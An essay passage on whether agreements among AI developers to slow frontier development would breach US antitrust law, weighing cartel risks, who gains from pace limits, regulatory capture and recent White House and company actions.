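Companies that agree to slow down together may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver.

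The American Conservative argues that the waiver would create a cartel, in which companies that now spend enormous sums to keep up with one another could all spend less without fear that a more ambitious competitor would overtake them. The article compares outside inspections to the published rates that railway companies once lobbied for, which exposed any member of the cartel that secretly cut its prices. The difficulty is real, because a safety agreement and a cartel both have to detect cheating, punish it and deal with newcomers, so a system that is good at enforcing one could also enforce the other.

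Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices or output. In his model, a common limit on research frees computing power for customers, who could use existing AI models more but would wait longer for better ones. He does not claim that customers would gain overall, because his model does not include prices. A government could reduce the risk of a cartel by setting the limit itself and letting companies compete on price.

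Sacks thinks no waiver is necessary. He told Amodei and Altman that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frightened them, they should "go ahead" and slow down. He said they already had commercial reasons to do so, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge claims. But he also said the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it", and an agreement between competitors is what raises the antitrust problem. If each company slowed down separately, it would risk losing ground to the other.

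A limit on pace could also protect the company that is already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous and that regulation can change it. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower one. He also objects to letting the industry police itself.

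The design of the limit affects how much the leader gains. If every developer had to cut its research by the same proportion, the leader would stay in front. If nobody could exceed a fixed level of capability, the others could catch up while the leader waited. That would create more rivals of equal strength, which might help prevent abuse of power, but the race could be closer than before once the limit rose.

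Regulation may hurt smaller companies even if they are far from the frontier. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws are meant to spare them, but start-ups dispute that the thresholds protect them from higher costs, according to Lawfare. Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, Fortune (2026) reports.

The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argue that a company may instead support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Either motive could lead a company to ask for the same law, so its support is weak evidence about whether a rule would serve the public. Whether the rule constrains the leading company and who can change it are more informative.

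### Developments since October

Trump described the Accord as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027.

For now, the companies set their own pace. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model did not oblige any other company to do the same. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.
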